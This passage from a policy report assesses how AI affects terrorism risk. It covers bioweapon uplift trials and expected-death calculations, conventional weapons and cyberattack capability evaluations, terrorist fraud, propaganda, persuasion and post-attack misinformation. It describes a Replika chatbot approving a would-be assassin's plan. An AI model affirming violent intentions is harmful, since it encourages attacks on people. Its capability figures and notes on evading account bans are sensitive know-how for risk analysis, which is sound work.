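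Other trials add little so far. Before releasing Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, Anthropic tested novices on planning how to acquire a biological weapon. According to Zhang and colleagues, the company found notable uplift, which contributed to its decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues also describe earlier uplift studies as extremely small, with perhaps eight to ten participants. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot with OpenAI's o1 model, was too small to produce a statistically significant result.

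None of these trials tested chemical weapons, and all of them used models from mid-2025 or earlier, which developers have since replaced. The laboratory trial also supplied the equipment and materials, so it did not test whether participants could obtain them, a stage at which many attackers would fail. Its result is the best available estimate for one part of the problem, but it is more than a year out of date.

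### From a test score to expected deaths

A success rate in a laboratory is not an estimate of how many people would die. Righetti converts one into the other for a deliberately narrow case: one to five people, acting for no organisation, who make a known virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. His method is a more detailed version of Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence:

Expected deaths a year = A × L × O × R × E × D

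A is the number of people with the education and money to try. L is the share who could make the virus in a laboratory, and O is the share of those who could also manage it in practice, without suppliers, the police or poor equipment stopping them. R is the share who would try in a given year. E is the chance that the release becomes an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does. Righetti estimates A, L, O and R separately for three groups.

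| Without AI help | Laboratory biologists with a PhD | Graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: people with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L: could make the virus | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| O: could manage it in practice | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Able to do it (A × L × O) | 20,100 | 66,000 | 66,000 |
| R: would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
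| Attacks a year | 0.0060 | 0.0020 | 0.0007 |

(Righetti's summary table describes O as the share of people "caught or stopped", but the body of the report uses it as a success rate, as here.)

The last row adds up to 0.0087 attacks a year, or about one every 115 years. Righetti puts E at 20%, which makes the yearly chance of an epidemic about 0.17%. With D at 2.5 million deaths, that comes to roughly 4,300 expected deaths a year. His own figures are lower, at 0.15% and 2,000 deaths, because he ran simulations that drew each input from a range, whereas the table multiplies single rounded values.

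Righetti then imagines an AI model that passes two tests. In a randomised trial, it raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus by ten percentage points, and it helps novices write attack plans that a panel of experts rates as satisfactory. L rises to 40% for the PhDs, 11% for the graduates and 1% for everyone else. R doubles for the two groups without a PhD. With the rounded inputs, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises eightfold, from 0.17% to 1.4%. Most of the increase comes from the science graduates, whose share of expected attacks grows from less than a quarter to nearly two-thirds. His simulations give a smaller rise, from 0.15% to 1.0%, and 12,000 additional expected deaths a year.

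### Testing the weakest input

R, the willingness to try, is the least certain input. Righetti estimated it for science graduates in two ways. He first counted past CBRN plotters who might have chosen a contagious agent if they could, which gave about 0.01 attempts per million people a year. A comparison with attempts to assassinate American presidents gave about 0.1. He settled on 0.03, with a plausible range from 0.003 to 0.3. Public records may also be badly incomplete. The United States has about one known case involving the poison ricin every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

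If every value of R is ten times too high, the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.017% without AI help and 0.14% with it. If every value is ten times too low, the chances are 1.7% and 14%. The increase is eightfold in both cases, so somebody who distrusts Righetti's estimate of intent can still accept that such a model would multiply the risk, but has no reason to accept any particular number of deaths.

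History narrows the range only slightly. At the top of the range, the chance of an attack would be almost 9% a year even without AI, and the chance of thirty years without one would be about 7%. But far fewer people could have made a virus thirty years ago, so the lack of attacks is weaker evidence against the high estimate than that 7% suggests. AI companies may have better evidence than the public databases. For example, Anthropic's September threat report also covers biological misuse.

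A weak point in the eightfold increase is the doubling of R, which Righetti bases on the argument that people are more likely to attempt something that looks feasible. Without the doubling, the yearly chance of an epidemic would be 0.8% instead of 1.4%, so nearly half of the increase comes from greater willingness to try, which no laboratory trial can measure. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* raises this doubt by asking whether the typical American mass shooter, who has no particular expertise, would choose a bioweapon over bullets if he had the chance.

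Hong and colleagues' trial, of which Righetti is a senior author, comes close to the laboratory test that he proposed. Mid-2025 models did not pass it. The trial's best estimate for the three core tasks is that AI multiplies success by about 1.3. If L rises by that much for the two groups without a PhD and nothing else changes, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.17% to 0.19%, which adds about 400 expected deaths a year. This is far below the hypothetical scenario, but the trial was too small to exclude that scenario, because a rise of ten percentage points from 6.6% lies just inside the confidence interval for its main result.

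Other forecasters produce similar numbers. Six experts and five "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction, reviewed Righetti's model and gave median estimates of 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) describes a larger survey, which asked 46 experts and 22 forecasters about any human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports that the median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting. Zhang and colleagues cite a test in which the leading model outperformed 94% of individual expert virologists, so AI may already meet the troubleshooting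 condition.

The agreement between the two estimates is limited evidence that either is accurate. They are not independent, because Righetti used the same 46 experts and 22 forecasters as one of his sources. The experts were also judging an event without precedent, so they have had no chance to learn from their mistakes.

### Radiological and nuclear attacks

A nuclear explosive requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Only states have managed the industrial effort needed to produce either, so terrorists would have to steal the material, buy it or receive it from a government. Advice from an AI model cannot replace the material, and guarding existing stocks does more to prevent a nuclear attack than anything an AI company can do.

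Radioactive material for a "dirty bomb" is easier to find, because hospitals and industry use it. Obtaining enough of it and handling it without injury or detection are still bigger obstacles than understanding how the device works. Such a bomb would probably kill few people through radiation, although the contamination and fear could be costly. CSIS also sees an immediate risk that terrorists could use drones and AI to attack places that already hold chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material. Damaging a site is closer to what terrorists already know how to do than building such a bomb.

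### Do explosives deserve equal attention?

Brobst argues that American AI companies hire CBRN specialists and fund work on CBRN threats but do relatively little about conventional weapons, which terrorists already use to kill thousands of people a year. He wants companies to treat both as similarly important, employ experts on terrorism and conventional arms, and strengthen safeguards around tasks such as translating weapons manuals. In his example, militants in Africa capture a heavy machine gun that none of them can operate, and AI translates a Russian manual into their own language. Former Boko Haram members have described using AI to deal with faulty weapons, which makes his example plausible.

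He also compares attacks of the same type. The Oklahoma City bombing killed many times more people than the Boston Marathon bombing, and the Islamic State's attacks in Paris killed 130 people, compared with 14 in San Bernardino. Brobst attributes these differences largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI can help with. The comparison is weaker evidence than he suggests, because the Oklahoma bombers also had to gather thousands of pounds of material and the Paris attackers belonged to an organisation. A chatbot could have told the Boston bombers how to build a larger bomb, but they would still have had to obtain the materials.

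Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) provides some direct evidence of what models can do with conventional weapons. It reports tests by the company's Frontier Red Team, some of which involved finding people. When estimating where ordinary outdoor photographs were taken, Claude Mythos Preview had a median error of 37 kilometres. The best 0.01% of players of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess locations from street images, have a median error of 151 kilometres on a similar task.

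In other tests, models had to write software that steers a simulated drone to a vehicle. Software written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 hit a parked, brightly coloured vehicle on 80% of launches and a moving one on 47%. Across all nine settings, it hit the vehicle on 20% of 540 launches, and no model's software coped consistently with camouflage, decoys or evasive driving. Software written by Kimi K3, an open-weight model, hit the parked vehicle on 15% of launches and had a hit rate of 1.6% overall.

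These are capability evaluations, not uplift trials, and no real drone flew. Anthropic regards the results as a lower bound because a human partner who searched the web and tested real hardware could correct many of the models' mistakes. It also expects access to materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint. The findings matter most for groups that already have drones and explosives, and much less for a lone attacker with a car and a knife.

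The main argument against Brobst is about scale. Suppose terrorists kill 5,000 people a year with guns and explosives, an illustrative figure, and AI raises that by 10%. The extra 500 deaths would be close to the 400 expected deaths a year that the laboratory trial implies for a virus made by a lone attacker. But if AI reached Righetti's hypothetical level, the virus would add 12,000 expected deaths a year on his figures, and deaths from guns and explosives would have to more than triple to match that increase.

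Brobst's case is therefore strong for the models terrorists have used so far, but weaker for the ones developers expect to build. Terrorists' willingness to cause an epidemic is uncertain, and could be higher or lower than Righetti assumes. If it is a tenth of what he assumes, the virus adds about 1,200 deaths a year even at the higher level, and explosives are again a comparable threat. Even so, the first clear evidence about an engineered epidemic might be the epidemic itself, which is a reason to set safeguards in advance.

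### Controls on materials

Every calculation above depends on how hard materials are to get, which AI companies do not control. After US Government Accountability Office investigators obtained bombing plans from consumer chatbots, Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* argued that how much this matters depends on the other defences, and that most are unfinished.

Explosive precursors are ordinary chemicals that people can use to make explosives. European Union Regulation 2019/1148 has restricted their sale to the public since February 2021 and requires sellers to report suspicious purchases. The United States has relied more on voluntary cooperation from shops. Congress told DHS in 2007 to regulate sales of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that bombers have used. DHS proposed rules in 2011 but had not completed them by the end of 2025.

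Chemical plants present a similar problem, since an attacker could steal from them or attack the plants themselves. DHS used to inspect high-risk sites under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which also let companies check staff against the government's list of suspected terrorists. Congress let the programme's legal authority expire in July 2023 and had not restored it by the end of 2025. DHS could still advise plants but could no longer compel them to follow its advice.

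For viruses, the main control is DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make custom DNA compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check the customer's identity. Righetti wrote in 2025 that governments had issued guidelines but no law required companies to follow them, that practice varied widely, and that some companies did not screen at all. In 2024, the White House tied screening to federal research money, but a May 2025 executive order directed officials to revise or replace that policy.

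Laboratory equipment is mostly easy to buy, and oversight of private laboratories is patchy. Officials discovered an illegal laboratory in Reedley, California, because it broke building rules. Many of Righetti's interviewees thought these obstacles were much easier to overcome than those in the laboratory work itself. In a 2009 report he quotes, the Defense Science Board said that nobody can keep dangerous biological material from a determined adversary.

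Controls can be valuable even if they stop only less determined attackers. Suppose that compulsory screening and better oversight cut O, the share of people who could manage an attack in practice, from 33% to 10% for everyone without a PhD. In Righetti's AI scenario, the yearly chance of an epidemic would then fall from 1.4% to 0.6%. The reduction would apply whichever AI model an attacker had consulted, including an open-weight one that no developer can monitor.

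## Could AI give terrorists the ability to mount damaging cyberattacks?

Terrorists have used hacking to gain publicity, steal money and collect the names of people to threaten. Nobody has documented a terrorist cyberattack that killed anyone or did lasting physical damage. One reason is that few terrorists have the skills to break into well-run computer systems, but AI models now supply some of those skills. Cyberattacks also need no dangerous materials, so attackers don't face controls like those on explosive precursors or DNA orders.

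### The record before AI

In January 2015, hackers calling themselves the CyberCaliphate took over the Twitter and YouTube accounts of US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East. They posted messages supporting the Islamic State. The hack embarrassed the military, which reported no breach of its own networks.

A theft later that year was more dangerous. Ardit Ferizi, a hacker from Kosovo, broke into an American company's server and stole the details of about 1,300 military and government employees. He passed them to the Islamic State, which published the list to threaten the people on it. An American court sentenced him to 20 years in prison. His hacking risked causing ordinary physical violence by helping attackers find their victims.

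Terrorists have a longer history of online fraud. Younes Tsouli, who ran websites for al-Qaeda in Iraq from London until his arrest in 2005, paid for some of them with stolen card details. Hamas, which has had territory and Iranian support, has gone further in hacking than most groups. Israel's army reported in 2017 and 2018 that Hamas members had posed as young women online and tricked soldiers into installing spyware on their phones. But Hamas used that access to gather intelligence and did not try to destroy anything.

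A destructive attack takes much more time and skill. In December 2015, hackers whom American prosecutors later identified as Russian military officers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. They had prepared for months, and the power was back within hours. A terrorist group attempting this would need specialists who could work unnoticed for just as long, and it might cause only a short blackout that looked like a technical fault. Guns and bombs are more reliable, and people can see at once that they are under attack.

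### Attacks by states, criminals and activists

State hackers or criminals, rather than terrorists, carried out many of the attacks that people cite as cyberterrorism. In April 2015, hackers using the CyberCaliphate's name took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air, but investigators later linked the attack to Russian state hackers. In 2021, criminals seeking a ransom carried out the attack that led to the shutdown of the Colonial fuel pipeline in the United States. Counting such attacks as terrorism would greatly exaggerate what terrorists can do.

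Activist hackers are harder to classify because they have a political cause. Defacing a website or leaking documents is not terrorism under the definition used here, because it is not violent, but disabling a hospital's systems to coerce a government would be.

The US Department of Homeland Security's threat assessment for 2025 treated terrorists and "malicious cyber actors" separately. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the department expected the cyber actors to use AI for malware and finding weaknesses in software. It expected terrorists and violent extremists to use AI for "their operations, messaging, and recruitment", but that wording leaves unclear whether the operations include hacking.

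### What AI models can now do

The most detailed public tests come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers. To take over the whole network, a model has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in three of ten attempts. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had finished in six of ten.

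| Model | Release | Average steps completed, of 32 | Attempts that finished, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Results in May 2026 | – | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | – | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | June 2026 | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 17 | 1 |

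Each version had only ten attempts, so the difference between three successes and six could be chance. A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", is better evidence that the newer version had improved. It focuses on operational technology, the computers that control machinery, so it is closer to the kind of attack that could cause physical damage. The first version never finished it because it got stuck in the office part of the network. The newer version finished it in three of ten attempts.

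AISI also gives models shorter tasks that each test a single skill. No model could complete the expert-level ones before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. AISI measures a task's length by how long an expert would need to complete it. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of task the best models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Both did so well on the longest tasks, which take experts eight hours or more, that AISI can no longer use this set of tasks to measure their limits.

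### What the simulation leaves out

AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders or defensive software, and models are not penalized for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. The attack starts inside the network, and the designers have made sure that a route through it exists, whereas real attackers must first gain access and may find no route.

AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable networks on its own, and that nobody can yet say whether it could attack well-defended ones. It plans tests with active monitoring and real-time responses to intrusions. The lack of defenders in the existing tests matters less for terrorism than for espionage. A terrorist who wants to frighten people can choose whichever clinic, town hall or small utility has the weakest defences, while a spy needs to get into one particular ministry,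 which probably defends its network. Attackers choose physical targets in the same way, moving on from a building with barriers to one without.

Even a low success rate could also be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. Kimi K3 finished in one attempt out of ten. If that reflects its true success rate and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tried it on ten equally weak networks would have about a 65% chance of taking over at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Repeating an attack is also cheap. AISI put the price of a full-length run at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. But the attacker might be unable to get into ten networks in the first place, or a failed attempt might alert the police.

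### Who can get the strongest models

A model gives terrorists no help if only vetted organisations can use it, however capable it is. The technology journalist Tom Quinn reports that Anthropic suggested Mythos Preview was too dangerous for public release. In September 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra at the "Critical" cyber level of its safety framework and similarly limited access to the model's full cyber abilities.

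Restricted release delays access to a model's abilities, but other companies catch up. By August 2026, four publicly available closed models had finished "The Last Ones", according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. The public gets these models with the safeguards on, so public access to that ability depends on how well the safeguards work.

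Some evidence suggests that safeguards help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the September report that also describes the Yemeni weapons cell, found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos or Fable. All the hackers it describes used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. Anthropic credits its safeguards, but few attackers may have had access to Mythos and Fable, which are stronger models, and the company can only count misuse that it detects. Banning users also has limits, because attackers can use other people's accounts. One criminal group stole a victim's login key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

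Developers cannot control how people use open-weight models once they are released. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed closed models by six to ten months. The safeguards on the two newer models barely interfered with AISI's tests.

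Newer results cover Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July. UK AISI and CAISI did not use them to estimate a lag, but Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, close to the 16 completed by Claude Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier. The gap was wider in a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. On 41 flaws, the most capable models gained full control of the target program 20 times on average, and Kimi K3 never did.

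If open-weight models continued to lag by four to seven months, they would match the first version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI warns against assuming this, because the open-weight models it measured had matched models from early 2026 and earlier, before the large improvement in April. Even so, governments that rely on terrorists lacking access to the best cyber models should probably expect that protection to last only months.

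### Has any terrorist group used AI this way?

There appears to be no publicly documented case of a terrorist group using AI to break into a network, write malware or attack infrastructure. Anthropic attributes the cases in its report to suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals. The Yemeni cell's software was for rockets, and the uses that former Boko Haram members reported did not include hacking.

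This absence is only moderately reassuring. Victims of hacking often cannot tell who attacked them, and Anthropic warns that an attack's sophistication is no longer a reliable clue. An intrusion that a terrorist group carried out for money might look exactly like one by ordinary criminals.

Anthropic's cases show how AI can help attackers who are not terrorists. A group it links to Russian espionage used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment, went from one stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. They also claimed that a breach at an energy company let them control the current in electric-car chargers in customers' homes. None of the other cases comes as close to a physical effect, but the criminals had an obvious reason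 to exaggerate this claim.

Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, but its examples better support the narrower claim that AI helps skilled attackers do more. Russian intelligence and ShinyHunters could hack before they had AI, so their cases mostly show skilled people working faster and with fewer staff. A person with no hacking experience who succeeded because of AI would be stronger evidence for the broader claim. Anthropic does say that an activist hacker and several unconnected criminals ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, which partly supports it.

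### AI-assisted fraud as terrorist finance

Fraud is the computer crime most clearly useful to terrorist groups. CSIS observes that many of them need money more urgently than exotic weapons, and expects AI to help them with scam messages, false identities, forged documents and fake charities. In *AI-Age Terrorist Financing*, Blazakis (2026) adds cyber theft and hiding the proceeds to that list, and argues that language models could produce many fundraising appeals, each tailored to a donor's culture.

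American officials take the possibility of terrorists using AI for fraud seriously enough to have issued guidance. *Terrorist Use of AI to Facilitate Fraud Requires Adaptability*, published by the Joint Counterterrorism Assessment Team (JCAT) on 17 June 2026, is for public safety officials and companies that "may encounter" such fraud. In JCAT, the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Counterterrorism Center work with state and local agencies. The team publishes such papers as occasional reference aids, so this one shows official concern but does not establish how common the fraud is.

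Evidence about terrorist fraud has mostly come separately from evidence about AI. SOFX, a military news site, reports that an INTERPOL assessment from March 2026 found terrorist groups in parts of Africa turning to online fraud and cryptocurrency scams. It also found that AI-enhanced fraud was 4.5 times as profitable as traditional methods. These findings don't show that African terrorist groups are earning 4.5 times as much. The groups may not be using AI, and the fraudsters who adopted it first may already have been the most successful.

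Still, terrorists would need only a tiny share of this market. The FBI's complaint centre recorded 22,364 complaints linked to AI in 2025, involving $893 million. A thousandth of that would be nearly $900,000, a large sum for a group that attacks with guns and homemade bombs. The extra money matters most to organisations that pay fighters and buy equipment, since a lone attacker with a knife hardly needs any. CSIS adds that terrorist groups are generally worse at fraud than specialised criminals, and that banks and regulators are getting better at detecting it.

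Any total will also depend on who counts as a terrorist. The United States has designated several Mexican cartels as terrorist organisations, and Counter Extremism Project's *Terrorist Financing Through Scams* describes how one of them used call centres to cheat American timeshare owners. This long-running criminal business now counts as terrorist finance because of the designation, although the callers' methods did not change. Statistics on AI-assisted terrorist fraud should list cartels separately, or drug traffickers' use of AI will look like adoption by jihadists or neo-Nazis.

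### Is it skill or intent that holds terrorists back?

Better AI models will change little if terrorists mostly do not want to mount cyberattacks, and the Islamic State's behaviour is some evidence that they do not. In 2014 and 2015 it had large revenues from oil and taxes, and criminals were already selling malware and stolen passwords, but nobody has documented it spending that money on a destructive cyberattack. When a skilled hacker, Ferizi, did help it, the group published a list of people to attack.

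But hiring a hacker is risky for a terrorist because the hacker may be an informer. Many criminals would also rather avoid customers who attract the attention of intelligence agencies. A terrorist who runs an open-weight model on their own computer doesn't have to rely on someone who might inform on them. The Islamic State's failure to buy these skills is therefore weaker evidence about what a similar group would do if it could get them privately and for a few dollars.

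Boko Haram's record is weak evidence for a similar reason. Its members reportedly used AI for fighting from about 2023, which suggests that they preferred physical violence to cyberattacks. But for most of that time, the available models were poor at hacking, so the group was not rejecting abilities like those of 2026 models.

Those who think lack of skill has been the main obstacle can point to people who already want the effects of a cyberattack. An executive at the security firm ClearVector told Fortune (2025) that AI lets even a small group without much money "make an impact". In 2023, American police arrested two neo-Nazis who had planned to black out Baltimore by shooting at electrical substations. They may have chosen rifles because they had them and did not know how to hack. CSIS describes a wider category of "nihilistic" extremists who hope for the collapse of society and have no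 supporters to alienate. For them, a long blackout might be an end in itself.

Established organisations seem to avoid cyberattacks mainly because they prefer visible violence, while individuals and small cells that want disruption seem to be held back more by lack of skill. If so, the first terrorist cyberattack made possible by AI is more likely to come from a few people against a poorly defended target than from the Islamic State against a national grid. Iran or another state could also give a group it sponsors the necessary skills. CSIS expects such help to stay limited, because sponsors want to avoid retaliation and keep control of what they hand over.

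Intent can also change quickly after a successful attack. Vehicle attacks spread through Europe after a lorry driver killed 86 people in Nice in 2016, although anyone with a driving licence could have done the same years earlier. One frightening cyberattack might persuade other extremists that the method works, and by then the tools would be widely available.

Governments can decide on most defensive spending without settling this argument, because the measures AISI recommends protect against criminals and terrorists alike. Those measures are regular security updates, strict control over who can log in, and good records of network activity. The argument matters for systems that offer criminals little profit but whose failure would injure or frighten many people. The owners of these systems may have seen few attacks so far and concluded that the systems need little protection.

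## How does AI affect terrorist propaganda, recruitment and false information?

Terrorists want an audience as well as victims, because an attack frightens people far away and footage of it can attract recruits and money. AI could help them reach that audience by making propaganda easier to produce, persuading people in private conversations, and making false information after an attack more convincing. There is good evidence that propaganda has become easier to produce, but much less evidence that any of this has led to more attacks.

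### Cheaper propaganda

American counterterrorism agencies reported in JCAT's *Violent Extremists’ Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that terrorists had so far used generative AI mainly to produce and spread content. CSIS notes that extremist groups used to need translators and media staff for this, which limited the languages they could use and the audiences they could reach. A single supporter can now use AI to translate a speech, clone a voice or illustrate a magazine.

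Islamic State supporters were early users of AI for propaganda. In March 2024, gunmen killed more than 130 people at a concert hall near Moscow. Supporters then circulated a video bulletin in which an AI-generated newsreader celebrated the killings in Arabic, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Al‑Qaida and the Islamic State Are Both Adopting AI*. *Slop Jihad*, an article in the Chilean newspaper La Tercera, reports that a news programme affiliated with the Islamic State began using AI presenters that year to release videos faster and more cheaply.

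CSIS argues that synthetic presenters also protect the people who make the videos, because a human narrator risks being identified. In 2022, for example, an American court sentenced Mohammed Khalifa, a Canadian who narrated English-language videos for the Islamic State, to life in prison.

In June 2025, the English-language magazine of the group's Afghan branch called AI literacy a religious duty for every Muslim, according to NDTV's *Al-Qaida And ISIS Are Using AI Very Differently. Here's How*. The publisher later stopped calling it a religious duty, reportedly after other jihadist groups ridiculed the claim, but kept the practical advice.

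Few researchers have measured how much AI-made propaganda exists. In an early count, Tech Against Terrorism archived more than 5,000 AI-generated items from terrorist and violent extremist spaces online. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Generation 'Slop Jihad'* (2026) describes a newer style among young jihadist supporters, who turn extremist material into cartoons and memes. One clip remakes an old Islamic State execution video with SpongeBob SquarePants as the killer. La Tercera reports that the institute's researcher Moustafa Ayad found 150 such clips on 71 TikTok accounts, with more than 5.4 million views in total.

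The clips averaged 36,000 views each, which is a substantial audience, though the 5.4 million total includes repeat views and views by people who were only curious or disgusted. TikTok rejected ISD's conclusions and said that it had removed all the clips, according to El Balad's *مرصد الأزهر يحذر من توظيف الذكاء الاصطناعي في إنتاج دعاية متطرفة*, an Egyptian news report. The removals came too late to prevent those views. Neither count shows whether the total amount of terrorist propaganda has grown, because neither compares AI-made items with items made by other means.

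The number of clips is also a poor guide to the number of committed supporters. El Balad reports that Aaron Zelin, a researcher at the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, thinks AI lets a wider range of people reuse extremist symbols to attract an audience with no previous interest in terrorism, including people drawn by curiosity or the prospect of online fame. Ayad found that some traditional supporters doubt that the clips' makers are true believers, although some accounts that used to share official propaganda now repost the clips.

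Supporters also use AI to alter old footage so that platforms will not recognise and remove it. Saltman and Gilmour (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe versions of the 2019 Christchurch mosque attack video in which cartoon characters cover the victims. This also makes the killings look like a game.

### From watching to acting

The Atlantic Council's *Countering terrorist propaganda in the age of AI* argues that governments should limit access to propaganda. It cites research finding that exposure to propaganda that justifies violence closely predicts whether someone adopts extreme beliefs. But people who already hold such beliefs are more likely to look for the propaganda, so the correlation does not show how much propaganda contributes to those beliefs. CSIS cautions that most propaganda fails, that many people who see extremist content reject it, and that exposure rarely leads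 automatically to violence.

How people come across propaganda matters too. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million people seek out a group's videos in a year and ten of them attempt an attack. A recommendation algorithm then shows the group's AI-made cartoons to another million people. If these new viewers are only a tenth as likely to act, the audience doubles but the number of attempts rises only from ten to eleven. Even that increase assumes the videos caused all ten of the original attempts, and some of those people would probably have attacked anyway.

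### What persuasion experiments show

The best experiments on AI persuasion concern subjects other than terrorism. *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (Goldstein et al., 2024) compared articles from covert propaganda campaigns linked to Russia and Iran with new versions written by GPT-3, a model from 2020. About 24% of Americans who hadn't read an article agreed with its main claim, compared with 47% of those who read the original propaganda and 44% of those who read GPT-3's version. Even an old model could cheaply produce text nearly as persuasive as the original.

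Conversation can also change firmly held beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people who believed conspiracy theories discussed them with a chatbot that argued against them. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from AISI and the University of Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are stronger evidence of persuasion than changed survey answers because the donors gave up money.

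Nobody knows whether this carries over to violent ideology, and researchers could not ethically test it directly. Donating money is cheap and legal, whereas carrying out a terrorist attack means risking prison or death and overcoming a strong objection to killing. The few people who might attack also differ from the average participant, so an average effect is weak evidence about them. They could be easier to persuade, because some already sympathise with a violent cause, and a chatbot can talk to a lonely person every day for months. The donation result applies most directly to terrorist fundraising, since a group running a fake charity wants people to donate, which is the behaviour Hackenburg and colleagues measured.

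### Chatbots as companions

In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a chatbot on Replika, an app that offers AI friends and partners. When he wrote that he was an assassin, the chatbot replied that it was impressed. In 2023, a court sentenced him to nine years.

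The chatbot reinforced Chail's plan but did not give him the idea. He had tried to join the armed forces earlier that year to get close to the royal family, and he began using Replika only in December. The judge also accepted that he had become psychotic. His messages can't show whether he would have gone ahead without encouragement. But many people who think about an attack never attempt one, so a chatbot that repeatedly approves of the plan could make an attack more likely, even if it never suggests violence.

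CSIS expects that terrorists could build chatbots to act as recruiters or mentors. In Chail's case, an ordinary commercial app encouraged him without any terrorist group's involvement. GIFCT (2025), a report by a working group of the technology companies' Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, warns that chatbots with memory and personalisation can strengthen harmful views over time and isolate vulnerable people. It considers the use of AI for recruitment, such as identifying people who may be receptive, less common than its use for radicalisation or attack planning.

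Jonathan Hall, the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, said that without further evidence of its use in practice, the threat from generative AI was "purely theoretical", Computer Weekly reported. That description is no longer accurate after the attack-planning cases of 2025 and 2026. His doubt about the technology's effectiveness remains reasonable for propaganda, because researchers can count clips and views but have not yet connected them to additional attacks.

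### False information after an attack

For hours after an attack, the public often knows little more than that it happened. CSIS notes that panicked witnesses frequently report several gunmen when there was only one, and officers may have to search for a second attacker who does not exist. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, amateur investigators online wrongly named a university student as a suspect. According to the Washington Post, the FBI then published photographs of the real suspects, partly to protect people the public had wrongly accused.

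False information can also lead crowds to attack innocent people. In July 2024, a teenager killed three girls in Southport, England. Social media users spread a false name for him and claimed that he was a Muslim asylum seeker, and the next evening rioters attacked police outside a mosque. Riots followed in other towns. Saltman and Gilmour mention AI-made racist pop songs linked to the riots that August, but anyone could have made up the false name without AI.

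Terrorist groups have also made false claims without AI. The Islamic State claimed responsibility for the 2017 Las Vegas shooting, but the FBI found no evidence of a link. A group could use AI to make such a claim more believable with a forged video of the attacker pledging loyalty to it. Saltman and Gilmour report that deepfakes in Indonesia have already shown the men who bombed Bali in 2002 urging people to carry out attacks.

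Chatbot mistakes can add to the confusion even if nobody intends to deceive. After gunmen attacked a Jewish festival at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025, the chatbot Grok misidentified genuine footage of a bystander disarming an attacker as an old video of a man climbing a tree.

These cases suggest that AI has so far mainly made existing kinds of rumour more vivid and numerous. No one appears to have published an estimate of how much police time AI-made fakes have wasted, or how many people they have brought onto the streets. CSIS argues that even brief confusion can benefit terrorists, because they often hope to provoke governments and communities into overreacting.

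Checking an image for obvious errors no longer gives much protection against AI-generated fakes. In 2024, JCAT advised officials to look for extra limbs, garbled text or a moving car with no driver, but better image generators now often avoid these errors. JCAT also advised them to establish where an image came from and find independent confirmation. Those checks are still useful, but they take time that police may not have.

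### How platforms share fingerprints of known content

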